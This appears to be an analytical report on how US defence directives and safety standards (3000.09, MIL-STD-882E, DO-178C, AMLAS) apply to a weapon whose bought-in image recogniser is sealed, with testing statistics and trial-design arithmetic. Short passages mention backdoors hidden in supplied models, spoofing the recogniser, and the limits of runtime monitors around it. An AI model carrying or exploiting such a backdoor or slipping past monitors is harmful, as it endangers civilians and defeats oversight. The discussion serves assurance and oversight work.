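The hardest requirement to meet is openness, which means that the weapon's technologies and data sources must be suitably "transparent to, auditable by, and explainable by" the relevant staff. On a strict reading, the Department's testers should be able to inspect the images the upstream supplier used to train the recogniser and the instructions the labellers followed. The integrator cannot provide these because it does not have them. On a looser reading, the data sources are the camera and other sensors the munition uses in flight, which the integrator can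 easily document. The strict reading fits the text better, because the principle of traceability also covers development processes and documentation. But that principle requires only an "appropriate understanding", so officials could decide that a summary from the supplier is enough.

An integrator can do more about robustness. The directive requires weapons to work against adversaries who adapt, and any AI in them to be resilient to spoofing and other attacks. Even with a sealed recogniser, the integrator can set out decoys, paint vehicles in odd patterns, put smoke in front of the camera and count the errors. If it also has the weights, it can calculate which small changes to an image would fool the recogniser. The directive's definition of failure also includes enemy infiltration of the industrial supply chain, which would cover a backdoor in the model. An ordinary trial would expose the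 backdoor only if a tester happened to show the camera its trigger.

Testing must also include "analysis of unanticipated emergent behavior", meaning unplanned behaviour that may arise only when several parts work together. The integrator is better placed than the supplier to find such behaviour because it has the camera, the flight software and the rest of the munition. It might discover that several munitions launched together all dive on the same truck. The directive does not specify a method for this analysis or how much of it is enough. Engineers given a sealed model would have to guess which cases to try, since they would not know, for example, that its training images contained few burning vehicles.

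Finally, testers must confirm that a weapon's "autonomy algorithms can be rapidly reprogrammed on new input data". Before fielding, tests must also show that engineers can do this fast enough to correct unintended behaviour. If the recogniser keeps mistaking a local type of bus for a tank, an integrator with a sealed model can raise the score threshold or take "tank" off the permitted list. Either change would prevent some wrong attacks, but the munition would also miss real tanks. To teach the recogniser the difference, the integrator needs the weights and the right to modify them, or a supplier that has promised to retrain the model within a fixed time. Testers would learn little from a demonstration without the supplier about how quickly the supplier would respond in a war.

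Retraining a model quickly is also only part of correcting it in time. Wood and Hamilton note that testing a model can take longer than its provider needs to develop the next version, and that small changes to the data or the training process can shift its behaviour significantly. A recogniser retrained so that the munition stops attacking buses might start missing tanks in snow. Someone has to check for such errors before the munition is used again, and a substantial change could also require a new senior review.

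### How the duties reach a company

The directive binds the Department's own organisations, including the military services, the combatant commands and the defense agencies, but does not assign duties to companies. If the Army buys the notional munition, the Army has to make sure that the munition's data sources are auditable and its AI is robust. The integrator has to help only as far as its contract requires.

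To be sure of getting the training records, the Army must ask for them in its contract with the integrator, the integrator must ask for them in its agreement with the subcontractor, and the subcontractor must have secured them in its licence from the supplier. If the licence leaves them out, the supplier can refuse to hand them over, and the Army has a duty it cannot carry out. The directive provides no standard contract clause and no list of records that a company should deliver.

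The directive also gives companies few technical details. The under secretary for research and engineering must oversee "concrete, testable requirements" for all the non-AI elements of a weapon. For AI, the same official and the CDAO must work out testable requirements for the ethical principles, and the CDAO issues guidance on testing. The directive refers to Military Standard 882E, the Department's general standard for system safety, for safety engineering. An integrator has to work out from these documents and its contract what evidence will satisfy the three officials.

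The senior review gives the government some leverage, because the officials can withhold approval until they receive the records. But the fielding review comes late, when the Department may already have spent most of the development money, and a refusal would then be expensive. For the version of the munition that needs no senior review, the programme office can rely only on its contract.

Wood and Hamilton propose starting the conversation earlier by having the military place legal and operational advisers inside defense firms, to give advice whenever the company asks. An adviser could warn the integrator, before it signs a license, that reviewers will want to see training records. This could prevent many gaps that come from ignorance. It would do less about a supplier that prefers to keep its data secret, because the advisers would have no power to demand anything and would probably work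 in the integrator's offices rather than the supplier's.

### What is public about reviews so far

In March 2019, more than six years after the directive was first issued, a Pentagon spokesperson said the Department had not yet required any weapon to go through a senior review. When DefenseScoop asked again in 2023, a senior official who worked on autonomy and AI replied in August that the Department had "started that process", that the details were classified, and that it was applying the rigour of the directive's new text. In September a spokesperson declined to comment on any particular weapon, and later would not say more about which systems had been reviewed. In June 2026 DefenseScoop still described the Department as largely unforthcoming about the reviews.

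There is good evidence that reviews were under way by 2023, but no public record shows which weapons officials approved, rejected or exempted, or whether a deputy secretary has ever granted a waiver. No weapon was reviewed before 2019, possibly because none needed it, because the services designed weapons to fit the exemptions, or because they dropped ideas that would have faced a slow and demanding process. People who want restraint would welcome the last of these, while Hegseth would consider it a drawback. The Department could help distinguish these explanations by publishing yearly totals of reviews, refusals, exemptions and waivers, without naming any weapons.

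Secrecy also prevents outsiders from knowing what evidence the officials have accepted about models bought from outside suppliers. The officials may have insisted on full training records every time, or never asked for them.

### Loopholes and vague terms

The directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", a standard that Liang notes has lacked a clear definition. It does not ban autonomous weapons or require a person to approve every attack, though many people believe it requires such approval. A statement quoted in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, for example, cites the directive for the claim that an operator "has always been in the loop". CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* explains that the phrase "human in the loop" does not appear in Department policy. A Senate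 draft would write the review into law and elaborate on the human-judgment standard.

The 2023 version also removed the word "human" before "operator" in the definition of an autonomous weapon. The glossary defines an operator as a person, as Human Rights Watch (2023) acknowledged, so the change is less alarming than it looks. Its broader complaint is that the directive permits autonomous weapons despite recognising many ways they can fail, such as jamming, decoys and unexpected situations. Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, which reviewed the text with Human Rights Watch, concluded that the directive could make these weapons easier to develop when it should be controlling them.

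The Department has defended its policy in general terms. In 2023 a spokesperson told DefenseScoop that the directive is meant to ensure that the Department can develop and field autonomous weapons safely, responsibly and lawfully if it needs them. Horowitz called the Department's approach "very responsible" and fundamentally sound. A flexible standard also has a practical justification. A ship's crew under attack from dozens of missiles has no time to approve each shot, while an operator whose munition is circling over a town may have several minutes. A single rule strict enough for the town would be too strict for the ship. But outsiders cannot yet see how officials have used this flexibility, which makes it much harder to defend.

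Others criticise the directive's scope. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, argues that nobody can agree on what counts as an autonomous weapon. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* takes up one such disagreement, arguing that people still apply the definition to the drone or munition, although target selection is moving into command software that combines sensor feeds and assigns targets to many weapons at once. It proposes a definition that expressly covers such software.

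The directive's existing wording may already address part of this problem. If a command program picks out a tank and sends the notional munition after it, no person has selected the target, so the munition cannot count as semi-autonomous. But the directive does not apply to systems that are not weapons, and a vendor could describe its program as a planning tool. The three officials might then review the munition closely without examining the model that chose the tank.

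## Whether existing safety and verification standards can be applied to a trained model

Directive 3000.09 leaves most of the engineering detail to the Department of Defense's Military Standard 882E, *System Safety*. The standard came out in May 2012, a few months before a neural network called AlexNet won a major image-recognition contest and made such networks the usual way to recognise objects. It was designed for hand-written software. Engineers can follow most of its steps for a trained model, but they have trouble with those it requires for the most dangerous software.

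The 882E standard covers the notional munition's recogniser even though the integrator bought it. The standard defines software to include computer data as well as instructions, and commercial and re-used items as well as new ones, so a file of weights counts as software. A separate instruction also requires the Department's own lead systems engineer on each programme to apply the 882E method, as DeLuca and Vega (2024) point out in *Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response (CHMR)*.

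### How Military Standard 882E grades software

Engineers start by listing hazards, which are conditions that could lead to a mishap. A mishap is an event that causes unintentional death, injury or loss, such as a weapon hitting a bus instead of its intended target, an enemy tank. Engineers rate the severity of each hazard as "catastrophic", "critical", "marginal" or "negligible". A hazard is catastrophic if it could kill someone or cost $10 million or more.

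For hardware, engineers combine severity with probability, which they can estimate from historical data such as how often a latch has failed. The standard drops probability for software, on the grounds that nobody can estimate it this way. Engineers instead rate how much control the software has over dangerous equipment. Severity and control together give a criticality index from 1 to 5, where 1 requires the most work.

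| Control category | What the software does | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Autonomous | Controls hazardous equipment, with no planned way to detect a fault and step in safely | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 2. Semi-autonomous | Controls such equipment but leaves time for independent safeguards, or shows information on which an operator must act at once | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
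| 3. Redundant fault tolerant | Needs a person or another system to complete a command, or informs critical decisions, with several independent safeguards for each hazard | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 4. Influential | Informs an operator's decisions, but the operator need not act to avoid a mishap | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 5. No safety impact | Neither controls hazardous equipment nor provides safety information | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

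At index 1, the programme must analyse the software's requirements, architecture, design and code, and do in-depth safety testing. At index 2 it can skip the code analysis, and at index 3 it can skip the design analysis as well. At index 4 it must do only safety testing, and at index 5 it need do nothing further.

In the munition's second mode, the software chooses what to attack. A mistake could kill a busload of people, so the severity is catastrophic. If nobody can intervene, the recogniser falls into category 1 and gets index 1. The integrator might add a video link and an abort button and argue for category 2, but the index for a catastrophic hazard would still be 1.

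The first mode is harder to classify. The operator completes the command by picking a box, which suggests category 3 and index 2. But category 3 also requires several independent safeguards, and a single operator watching the same blurred video that the recogniser processes is a rather weak one. A strict safety reviewer could put this mode in category 2, with index 1. The reviewer should also grade the tracker, the software that follows the chosen object, because the operator has no time to react if it jumps from the tank to a bus beside it in the last second of the dive.

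These categories are separate from the directive's definitions. A supervised interceptor that defends a base can be exempt from senior review and still have software at index 1.

### Which required tasks have no counterpart in a neural network

The Joint Services – Software Safety Authorities' *Software System Safety Implementation Process and Tasks Supporting MIL-STD-882E* (2018) describes the software safety tasks. Engineers trace each safety requirement to the design, the implementation and the hazard it addresses. For the most critical software, they also identify the modules that matter for safety and analyse their code.

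A neural network's weights do not correspond to separate requirements, so some of these tasks have nothing to work on.

| Task | Ordinary software | The trained recogniser |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements analysis | Check that each rule is complete and testable | Possible for error rates and speed, but nobody can write a full rule for what a tank looks like |
| Requirements tracing | Follow each rule to the code that carries it out | No direct counterpart, because no group of weights carries out one rule |
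| Architecture analysis | Check how parts connect and what happens if one fails | Possible for the system around the model, such as its response to a frozen camera |
| Design analysis | Check the logic of each module | No direct counterpart, since the layout of the layers reveals little about what the network learned |
| Code analysis | Read the instructions for errors | Possible for the short program that runs the network, but this does not explain its decisions |
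| Safety testing | Run normal, extreme and faulty inputs | Possible, but testers have no code to suggest which inputs might cause trouble |

Nagy and Sivapragasam (2021) reached much the same conclusion for the Navy in *Functional Hazard Analysis and Subsystem Hazard Analysis of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Functions*. They judged that engineers probably could not complete all the index 1 tasks for a learned function that could cause a catastrophic mishap. Exhaustive testing cannot replace those tasks, because even a black-and-white image of 32 by 32 pixels has 2¹⁰²⁴ (about 10³⁰⁸) possible versions.

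Mathematical verification can fill a little of the gap. For an image x, a program can sometimes prove that the recogniser f gives the same label to every slightly altered image x′:

f(x′) = f(x) whenever no pixel differs by more than ε

A verification program can prove that changing an image by no more than a small amount, ε, will not change the label a model gives it. Faint noise, for example, will not cause the model to relabel a correctly labelled bus as a tank. But each proof covers only one image, and it would hold even if the original label were wrong. It does not cover the same bus seen from another angle, because that image differs by far more than ε. The program also needs the model's weights, which an integrator with a sealed recogniser does not have.

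### What happens when a task cannot be done

The standard does not ban software because a task was missed. If the index 1 tasks are incomplete, engineers must record the software's contribution to risk as "High". The programme manager then decides whether to pay for the missing work or ask for formal acceptance of the risk. The weapon's users must also agree in writing before anyone accepts a High or Serious risk. In a major programme, the service's acquisition executive, who ranks well above the programme manager, normally decides whether to accept a High risk.

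This gives the manager a choice with hand-written software, where the analysis can be bought, but nobody can work out line by line what the recogniser's weights mean, whatever the budget. A senior official must therefore sign for a High risk, or the service must approve a different set of tasks. The standard allows such tailoring, and parts of the military have been working on it. Nagy and Sivapragasam set out to develop tasks suited to learned functions, and DSIAC's *Adapted Risk Assessment for Safety Certification of AI based Mission Software Applications* (2024) presents an approach from Army aviation. *System Safety Process for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning in Uncrewed Systems*, by Devoid and Middendorf, also calls for a specialised process.

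Requiring a signature from an official at the right level may be reasonable, because it makes one person responsible for a gap that might otherwise stay hidden in a subcontractor's files. But if every learned component that could kill someone gets a High rating, the rating no longer distinguishes carefully trained recognisers from carelessly trained ones, and officials may get used to signing.

If a contract cites the standard without naming particular tasks, only the standard's definitions and general requirements bind the company. The government does get rights to use the data in the hazard log and any studies or test results that the contractor produces for the log under the contract. These rights would cover a new test of the recogniser on buses, but probably not images that the upstream supplier collected years earlier for other customers.

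No new edition has come out to fix these problems. The latest amendment, Change 1, dates from September 2023. Hales (2023) reports in *Department of Defense Joint System Safety Standards Working Group Status* that the amendment defined civilian harm and added measures to reduce it to the requirements that must flow down to suppliers. Hales lists no change to the software tables. The working group also looked for an industry standard that could replace 882E. It found one serious candidate out of 31 and rejected it, partly because it gave too little guidance on hazard analysis.

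DeLuca and Vega's *MIL-STD-882E* (2024) reports that a technical group had identified 62 gaps in 882E by October 2024. The Air Force was to write a revision, 882F, if the working group recommended it and a higher council approved. GlobalSpec's catalogue entry *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023) lists Change 1 as the current version, and the document history in GlobalSpec's *Standard Practice for System Safety* (1996) does not list 882F.

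### Code coverage in civil aviation

Civil aviation has a stricter software standard, DO-178C, which military aircraft programmes also often use. It sorts software into five levels according to how bad a failure would be. At the higher levels, companies must show that every requirement is implemented in code and that all the code traces back to a requirement.

They must also measure how much of the code their tests exercise. At Level A, for software whose failure could be catastrophic, the measure is modified condition/decision coverage. Tests must show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. For example, suppose a program releases a weapon only if

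armed AND (confirmed OR override)

The three conditions have eight combinations, but four well-chosen tests are enough:

| Armed | Confirmed | Override | Release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| No | Yes | No | No |
| Yes | No | No | No |
| Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

The first two rows differ only in "armed", the first and third only in "confirmed", and the last two only in "override". If tests based on the requirements never run some of the code, either a test or a requirement is missing, or the code should not be there.

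Code coverage testing works because a programmer put the logic into the code's decisions. In many neural networks, the main decision in the code is whether a number is greater than zero. The computer makes that check millions of times for each image and almost certainly gets both true and false results. One image can therefore give complete coverage of that decision, even if the network's weights are random.

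Testers could instead record which of the network's n units switch on for each image, but there are up to 2ⁿ on-off patterns, far too many to cover, and testers would have no requirement to compare each one with. An integrator could also try to treat the weights as a data file, which DO-178C allows companies to verify separately from the code. The integrator would then need requirements specifying what the values should be, but nobody can write those, which is why developers train the network to find the values.

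### The aviation standard for machine learning

SAE and EUROCAE, two bodies that write aviation standards, have been jointly writing a document to fill this gap, called ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe. It adds a process for developing the model between the aircraft's requirements and the software. A company first defines the conditions in which the model must work, then uses them to set requirements for the data, such as how many images of runways in rain it needs. It must then show that the data meet those requirements, that the test data are separate from the training data, and that the trained model performs well across the defined conditions.

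Finally, the company describes the model precisely enough for programmers to reproduce it on the aircraft's computer. DO-178C can then apply to the code that runs the model. So an inspector would trace a requirement about rain to a set of images and a test result rather than to a line of code.

The drafts focus on models that engineers train on labelled data and then freeze, so they would cover the munition's recogniser but not a system that kept learning in flight. The document was still a draft in 2025, so a company that wants to cite it in a contract would need to check whether an edition has been published and whether the company's certification authority accepts it.

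Even a finished standard would transfer imperfectly to weapons. Runway markings and lights follow published rules, while an enemy changes the appearance of its tanks to confuse the weapon. A defined set of conditions can include known types of camouflage, but not types the enemy has yet to invent. The aviation process also requires records of the training data, which the munition's integrator does not have.

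### Assurance cases and the six stages of AMLAS

An assurance case is a written argument that links claims about a system to the evidence for them. The company has to explain why its evidence is good enough, rather than complete a fixed list of tasks. For example, it might claim that in dry, open country the recogniser mistakes fewer than 1 bus in 1,000 for a tank. It would then present test results and argue that the test images resemble what the munition's camera will see.

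Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) warn in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* that claims and test results without a sound argument connecting them give only the appearance of assurance. Their warning concerns AI agents that help run military operations, but it applies equally to an image recogniser. Jin (2025) proposes a claims-based process meant to help the Department field AI quickly without missing critical risks.

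The best-known method for building such a case for a learned component is AMLAS, which researchers at the University of York published in 2021. It has six stages, each with its own evidence and argument template. The table shows how it applies to the munition.

| Stage | What the company must show | Who can complete it for the munition |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | What the learned component does in the system, and what safety demands of it | The integrator |
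| 2. Safety requirements | Measurable targets for performance and robustness | The integrator, ideally with the supplier's advice |
| 3. Data management | Relevant, complete, accurate and balanced data, with a record of how people gathered and labelled it | Only the upstream supplier for the original images; the subcontractor for the government images |
| 4. Model learning | Sound choices of model and training method, with a development log | Only the upstream supplier for the original weights; the subcontractor for the fine-tuning |
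| 5. Model verification | Performance against the targets on data that the developers did not use | The integrator or an independent tester, but they need the supplier to confirm that the test images are new to the model |
| 6. Deployment | Safe behaviour inside the full system, including when the model is wrong | The integrator |

Without the supplier's help, the integrator can complete stages 1, 2 and 6 and most of stage 5, but not stages 3 and 4. It could write "the training data included enough snow" as an assumption and leave the evidence blank. A reviewer would then see which evidence was missing and could limit the munition to places without snow. Under 882E, the recogniser would only carry a High risk because of its incomplete tasks.

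An assurance case can also be badly wrong because its author usually wants the system to pass. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire and crashed in Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. BAE Systems had recently prepared a safety case for the fleet. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the safety case had missed the danger that probably destroyed the aircraft, and that the people involved had assumed from the start that the Nimrod was safe. The engineers could inspect the whole aircraft, while an integrator who fills in an assurance case for a sealed model has much less to work from and at least as much reason to be optimistic.

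### Who must supply the evidence in Britain and NATO

The British Ministry of Defence issued JSP 936, its directive on dependable AI, in November 2024. It covers AI from planning to disposal and calls for named senior people to take responsibility for it. The directive binds the Ministry's own staff, as Directive 3000.09 binds the Pentagon's, so a team buying the munition would have to ask for the evidence in its contract.

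Britain has more experience than the United States of asking contractors for safety arguments as well as test results. Its general safety standard for defence systems, Defence Standard 00-056, centres on the safety case, and a contract can require the company to supply the evidence behind it. AMLAS fits easily into that practice. In the United States, a programme office that wanted an AMLAS case from its integrator would have to ask for one in addition to the MIL-STD-882E tasks.

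MIL-STD-882E directs engineers to AOP-52, NATO's guide to software safety in munitions, but that guide predates 882E and does not solve the problem of analysing a model's weights. AQAP-2110, NATO's quality standard for contractors, is more useful for establishing who must supply what, because it requires the main supplier to pass relevant contract requirements on to its own suppliers. But if the original contract does not require training records, the main supplier has no such requirement to pass on.

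### A quality model for when one company trains and another builds

The Software Engineering Institute, a research centre at Carnegie Mellon University that the Department sponsors, has worked on the more practical problem that suppliers often test a model without knowing what the surrounding system needs. In *Quality Model for Machine Learning Components*, Lewis, Ozkaya and colleagues (2026) set out a common list of properties that suppliers and system developers can use to agree on requirements. They designed it partly for organisations that buy in a model or contract out its development.

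Researchers collected 163 quality attributes from three international standards and two studies and removed duplicates. They separated properties that a developer can test on the model from those that appear only in the complete system, such as whether a component can share a computer with other programs without slowing them down. The model's developer cannot test this alone, but the integrator can turn it into a limit on memory or running time that the developer can test. The final list has 30 attributes in seven categories.

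The institute's free tool, MLTE, guides a developer through these attributes and offers sample test code for each. For the munition, the integrator could specify how many frames per second the onboard computer must process and how much blur to expect in a dive. The supplier would then test the model's speed and its accuracy on blurred images as well as sharp ones. This requires the integrator to give information to the supplier, whereas most of the argument about bought-in models is about what the supplier should tell the integrator. Secrecy may be an obstacle here too, since the integrator may not be allowed to reveal how steeply the munition dives.

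The evidence for the quality model comes from a survey of 22 invited practitioners. When asked what they test or should test, they named accuracy in about 19% of all answers, far more often than anything else. Most other properties came up only once or twice. The practitioners also agreed that testing a wider range of attributes would find problems earlier. The survey is good evidence that people neglect such tests, although the sample is small. It does not show that projects using MLTE have fewer failures. MLTE also cannot make a supplier produce the evidence it is designed to organise.

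### Putting a conventional monitor around the model

Engineers have another reply to all this. They can leave the neural network unexplained and surround it with simple software that they can verify. The network proposes an action, and a monitor checks it against fixed rules. If the action breaks a rule, the monitor blocks it and switches to a safe alternative. The probability of a harmful action is then

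P(model proposes it) × P(monitor misses it, given that the model proposes it)

Engineers need to know very little about the first factor if they can show that the second is close to zero whatever the model does.

This works well for keeping an aircraft above a minimum height. The monitor reads the altimeter, calculates whether the aircraft still has room to pull up, and takes over if that room is about to run out. It works because instruments measure height reliably, a safe alternative exists, and there is time to carry it out. Similar monitors could keep the munition inside a permitted area, stop an attack after a set time, or prevent the warhead from arming too close to the launcher. The Department of Defense's *UxS Precepts* (2021), a safety guide for unmanned systems, covers "deterministic checkpoints" alongside safe machine learning. Richard and colleagues likewise list enforceable limits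 during operation among the claims developers might still be able to support for AI agents, if the methods mature.

A monitor can also reduce the work that 882E requires. Nagy and Sivapragasam recommend adding independent safeguards to move a learned function into a less critical control category. For a catastrophic hazard, the index improves only once the function reaches category 3, and then only from 1 to 2. This removes the code analysis but not the requirements and design analysis. The monitor is safety-critical because it guards against a catastrophic hazard, but engineers can analyse it in the ordinary way.

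Their example shows the limit of the approach. They imagined two robots that carry hazardous packages to one particular person, where delivery to anyone else would be catastrophic. The robots navigate by GPS until they are close, when a separate switch hands control to an image recogniser. Conventional software can ensure that the recogniser takes over only within a certain distance of the recipient, but it cannot determine whether the person ahead is the recipient or someone with a similar profile.

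Target identification in a weapon has the same difficulty. To block an attack on a bus, the monitor has to identify the object as a bus. If engineers could write simple rules for that, they would not have needed the neural network. They can write partial rules, such as using a rangefinder to help estimate an object's length and rejecting anything much longer than a tank. That would protect many buses, but not a lorry or tractor about the size of a tank. It would also reject some real tanks, for instance if one stood directly behind another.

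The integrator might add a second recogniser and attack only if both say "tank". Suppose each wrongly labels 2 buses in 100 as tanks. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong about the same bus with probability

0.02 × 0.02 = 0.0004

or 4 times in 10,000. But the same mud, shadow or odd angle may fool both. If the second recogniser is wrong about half the buses that fool the first, the probability is

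0.02 × 0.5 = 0.01

or 1 in 100, which is 25 times higher. The two are especially likely to fail together if their makers started from the same pre-trained weights or bought images from the same data firm, and the integrator would need both suppliers' records to find out.

An area limit can reduce the harm done by the recogniser's mistakes. If the munition may attack only within a stretch of desert that civilians have left, it will encounter few buses that it could mistake for targets. The monitor can enforce the boundary almost perfectly. The safety of the attack then depends much more on whether the commander is right about who is inside the area.

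## Whether testing the finished weapon can replace knowledge of how its model was trained

A conventional monitor cannot tell a tank from a bus, so testers must still measure how often the notional munition's recogniser confuses the two. They can do this in trials of the complete munition with an inert warhead. These trials can also expose faults that appear only once the model is installed. For example, engineers often compress a network to fit a small onboard computer, and the compressed version may make mistakes that the original did not.

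Trials could also give a valid statistical estimate of a munition's reliability without any knowledge of how its model was trained or what it learned, but only if testers ran a great many of them and drew them at random from the situations in which commanders will use the munition. Testers can't draw such a sample because those situations will arise in a future war.

### How many trials it takes

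Let p be the share of encounters in which the munition makes a serious mistake, such as attacking a bus. The chance that it gets through n independent trials without a mistake is (1 − p)ⁿ. Testers set p to the error rate they want to rule out, and choose a small probability, α, of passing a weapon that is that bad. If they allow no mistakes at all, the number of trials they need is

n = ln(α) / ln(1 − p)

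rounded up. To show an error rate below 1% with α at 5%, they need 299 trials. To show a rate below 0.1%, they need 2,995. Testers call this 95% confidence, meaning that a weapon with an error rate at or above the limit would pass at most 5% of the time. It does not mean that a weapon that has passed is 95% likely to be good enough, which also depends on how good such weapons usually are.

Allowing no mistakes is hard on good weapons. A munition with a true error rate of 0.5%, half the limit, would still make at least one mistake in 299 trials about 78% of the time. Testers can permit one mistake if they find the smallest n for which

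(1 − p)ⁿ + n · p · (1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹ ≤ α

For the 1% limit, this raises the number of trials from 299 to 473. Permitting two mistakes raises it to 628.

These figures apply to an average over whatever mix of conditions the testers chose, but a commander planning a winter operation needs the figure for winter. Showing an error rate below 1% separately in each of twelve conditions, such as four kinds of terrain in three kinds of weather, would take 12 × 299 = 3,588 trials with no mistakes allowed. A munition that erred 0.1% of the time in every condition would have only about a 3% chance of completing them all without a mistake, so in practice testers would have to allow some mistakes and run even more trials. The Collaborative Combat Aircraft's twelve possible pairings of aircraft and software would also need 3,588 error-free trials to meet the same standard if testers assumed that no results from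 one pairing applied to another.

The trials also have to be independent. Ten passes over the same tank on one afternoon share the same light and the same mud, so a recogniser that gets the first pass right will probably get the others right too. A standard correction for this is

n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1) · ρ)

where m is the number of passes per flight and ρ measures how alike the results within a flight are, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). With 300 passes, ten to a flight, and ρ at 0.5, the testers have the equivalent of about 55 independent trials. If all went well, they could claim an error rate below roughly 5%. Video exaggerates the problem, because a minute of it contains well over a thousand frames that are nearly the same picture.

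Repeated testing may be feasible for a cheap munition that can land and fly the same route again every day, but several hundred realistic trials, let alone several thousand, may be impractical for an expensive missile.

### Why a result holds only for conditions like those tested

Distribution shift is a difference between the conditions in which engineers trained or tested a model and those in which people use it. Suppose the munition errs 1% of the time in the conditions that testers tried, which make up nine-tenths of its encounters in war. The remaining tenth take place in snow, which nobody tried, and there it errs 20% of the time. Its overall error rate is

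0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 20% = 2.9%

That is almost three times what the trials showed, and more trials in dry country, however many, would still give a figure of 1%. If testers know nothing about the missing tenth, they can conclude only that the overall rate is between 0.9% and 10.9%.

An enemy can greatly increase the error rate by choosing when and where to fight. If enemy commanders notice that the munition does badly in snow and arrange for half of all encounters to happen there, the same munition's error rate rises to 10.5%.

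Makers of self-driving cars have a similar problem. If human drivers cause one death in every 100 million miles, a company would have to drive about 300 million miles without a death to show that its cars do better. The industry therefore declares an operational design domain, a list of the roads, speeds and weather in which a car is meant to drive, and tests scenarios sampled from that list. Richard and colleagues considered borrowing the idea for military command software. They point out that a car's driving conditions can be written down fairly well in advance, while a battlefield is contested and much harder to specify. The camouflage that a recogniser will encounter is also much harder to specify.

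Supporters of whole-weapon testing can reasonably reply that the munition should be used only in conditions like those in its trials. This works for conditions that people can see and name, such as snow, but less well if the model depends on something no one would think of. Suppose almost all the pictures of tanks in the training data came from one military range with pale gravel tracks. The network may have learned to recognise the gravel as well as the tank. It would do well in trials on that range but might fail where there is no gravel, and commanders would not know to check for it.

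### How training records tell testers where to look

Suppose testers can afford 300 trials and have identified 100 combinations of terrain, weather, light and camouflage. Without any information about the training data, they might reasonably give each combination three trials. If the munition errs 20% of the time in one of them, the chance that they see even one mistake there is

1 − 0.8³ ≈ 49%

Now suppose the supplier's records show that ten of the combinations hardly appear in the training images. The testers can give those ten 20 trials each and spread the other 100 trials over the rest. If the bad combination is among the ten, the chance of seeing a mistake rises to

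1 − 0.8²⁰ ≈ 99%

The records have roughly doubled the chance of finding the fault without any extra flying. They would also help testers interpret an isolated mistake. One error in three trials at dusk could be bad luck, but it looks more serious if the training data contained almost no pictures taken at dusk.

Records can also mislead. A supplier may have used thousands of snow scenes and still have a recogniser that does badly in snow, perhaps because the labellers missed half the white vehicles. If the records make the bad combination look safe, the second plan gives it only about one trial and is worse than the first. Training records are therefore a poor substitute for trials, and the best case for them is that they make a limited number of trials more informative. The disaster officials reasoned this way when they expected their damage model to err in regions missing from its training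 imagery.

### Test images that the model has already seen

A score can also be wrong because some of the test images were in the training data. Engineers call this leakage. If a share s of the test images are ones that the model has seen, its measured error rate is

(1 − s) · e_new + s · e_seen

Suppose the recogniser gets 5% of new images wrong but none of the images it was trained on, because it has practically memorised them. If 40% of the test images come from the training set, its measured error rate is 3%. A programme office with a limit of 4% would accept a model it should have rejected.

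A computer can easily find exact copies if somebody has both the training and test images, but near-copies are more troublesome. If a labelling firm shuffles the frames of one video and sends half to the training set and half to the test set, no frame appears twice, but almost every test frame closely resembles one used to train the model. To prevent this, engineers have to divide the data by flight or by place, and only someone who knows which flight each frame came from can check that they did.

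Testing the finished weapon in live trials largely avoids leakage (test images appearing in the training data), because the munition takes its pictures after engineers have frozen the model's weights. But this advantage does not help if the supplier trained the model on pictures of the same few vehicles at the same test range, which is quite likely where captured or imitation enemy tanks are scarce.

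For stored images, a supplier that wants to keep its training data secret could give the testers a digital fingerprint of each training image, designed so that similar images have similar fingerprints. The testers could then look for matches with their test images without seeing the supplier's. In civilian guidance, the White House budget office advises agencies to use test data that the vendor cannot access and to test before they award a contract, according to Biometric Update's *GAO warns federal AI procurement is repeating the same mistakes*. This prevents a vendor from training on the agency's copy of the test data, but the vendor may already have bought the same images and trained on them.

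### The Department's guidance on testing AI

The CDAO's test frameworks divide testing into four levels: the model alone, the model within the larger system, the people who work with it, and the whole system on a realistic mission. The frameworks are advisory, so a supplier has to follow them only if its contract requires it. According to Newsroom America's *Department of War Renames CDAO as Super Intelligence Office* (2026), the Department renamed the CDAO the Super Intelligence Office on 13 November 2026 and announced that existing programmes would continue. Vincent (2026) reports in *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* that experts have urged the Pentagon to give the public more information about the office, as the CDAO used to.

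The Department also has guidebooks for developmental testers, one on AI-enabled systems and a newer one on autonomous systems (Department of Defense, 2025). GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025) notes that such guidance is generally not binding. In the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems*, the developmental-test office acknowledges that the methods and tools are still emerging and that comprehensive testing has become difficult for many AI components.

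DoD Manual 5000.101, the binding document that DOT&E issued in December 2024 for operational and live-fire testing, distinguishes four sets of data. Developers adjust the model's weights on a training set and use a validation set to choose settings, such as how large each adjustment should be. They share a test set with the government so both sides can measure the finished model in the same way. Operational testers keep a fourth, independent set to themselves. It must have no images in common with the other three, and it must include examples unlike the training data to show how the model performs in new conditions. DOT&E expects this set to grow over time.

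Testers can follow these rules strictly only if they know what was in the supplier's training set. The Department therefore holds that trials of the finished weapon cannot replace information about how its model was trained.

The manual also requires testers to define the operational space (the conditions in which the weapon is supposed to work) and to justify their conclusions across all of it. For the munition, they could make a grid of terrain, season, light, distance and camouflage, and mark the combinations for which they have evidence. The officials who approve the weapon could then see which combinations lack evidence.

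A grid soon has too many cells to test. Ten conditions that are each either present or absent, such as snow, smoke and netting, make 1,024 combinations. Designed experiments reduce the number of trials. In one method, combinatorial testing, testers can choose six trials that together include every combination of any two of the ten conditions, for instance snow with smoke, snow without smoke, smoke without snow, and neither. The manual lists this among the methods that testers should draw on. Six trials can expose a gross fault that appears whenever two particular conditions occur together, but they cannot measure an error rate.

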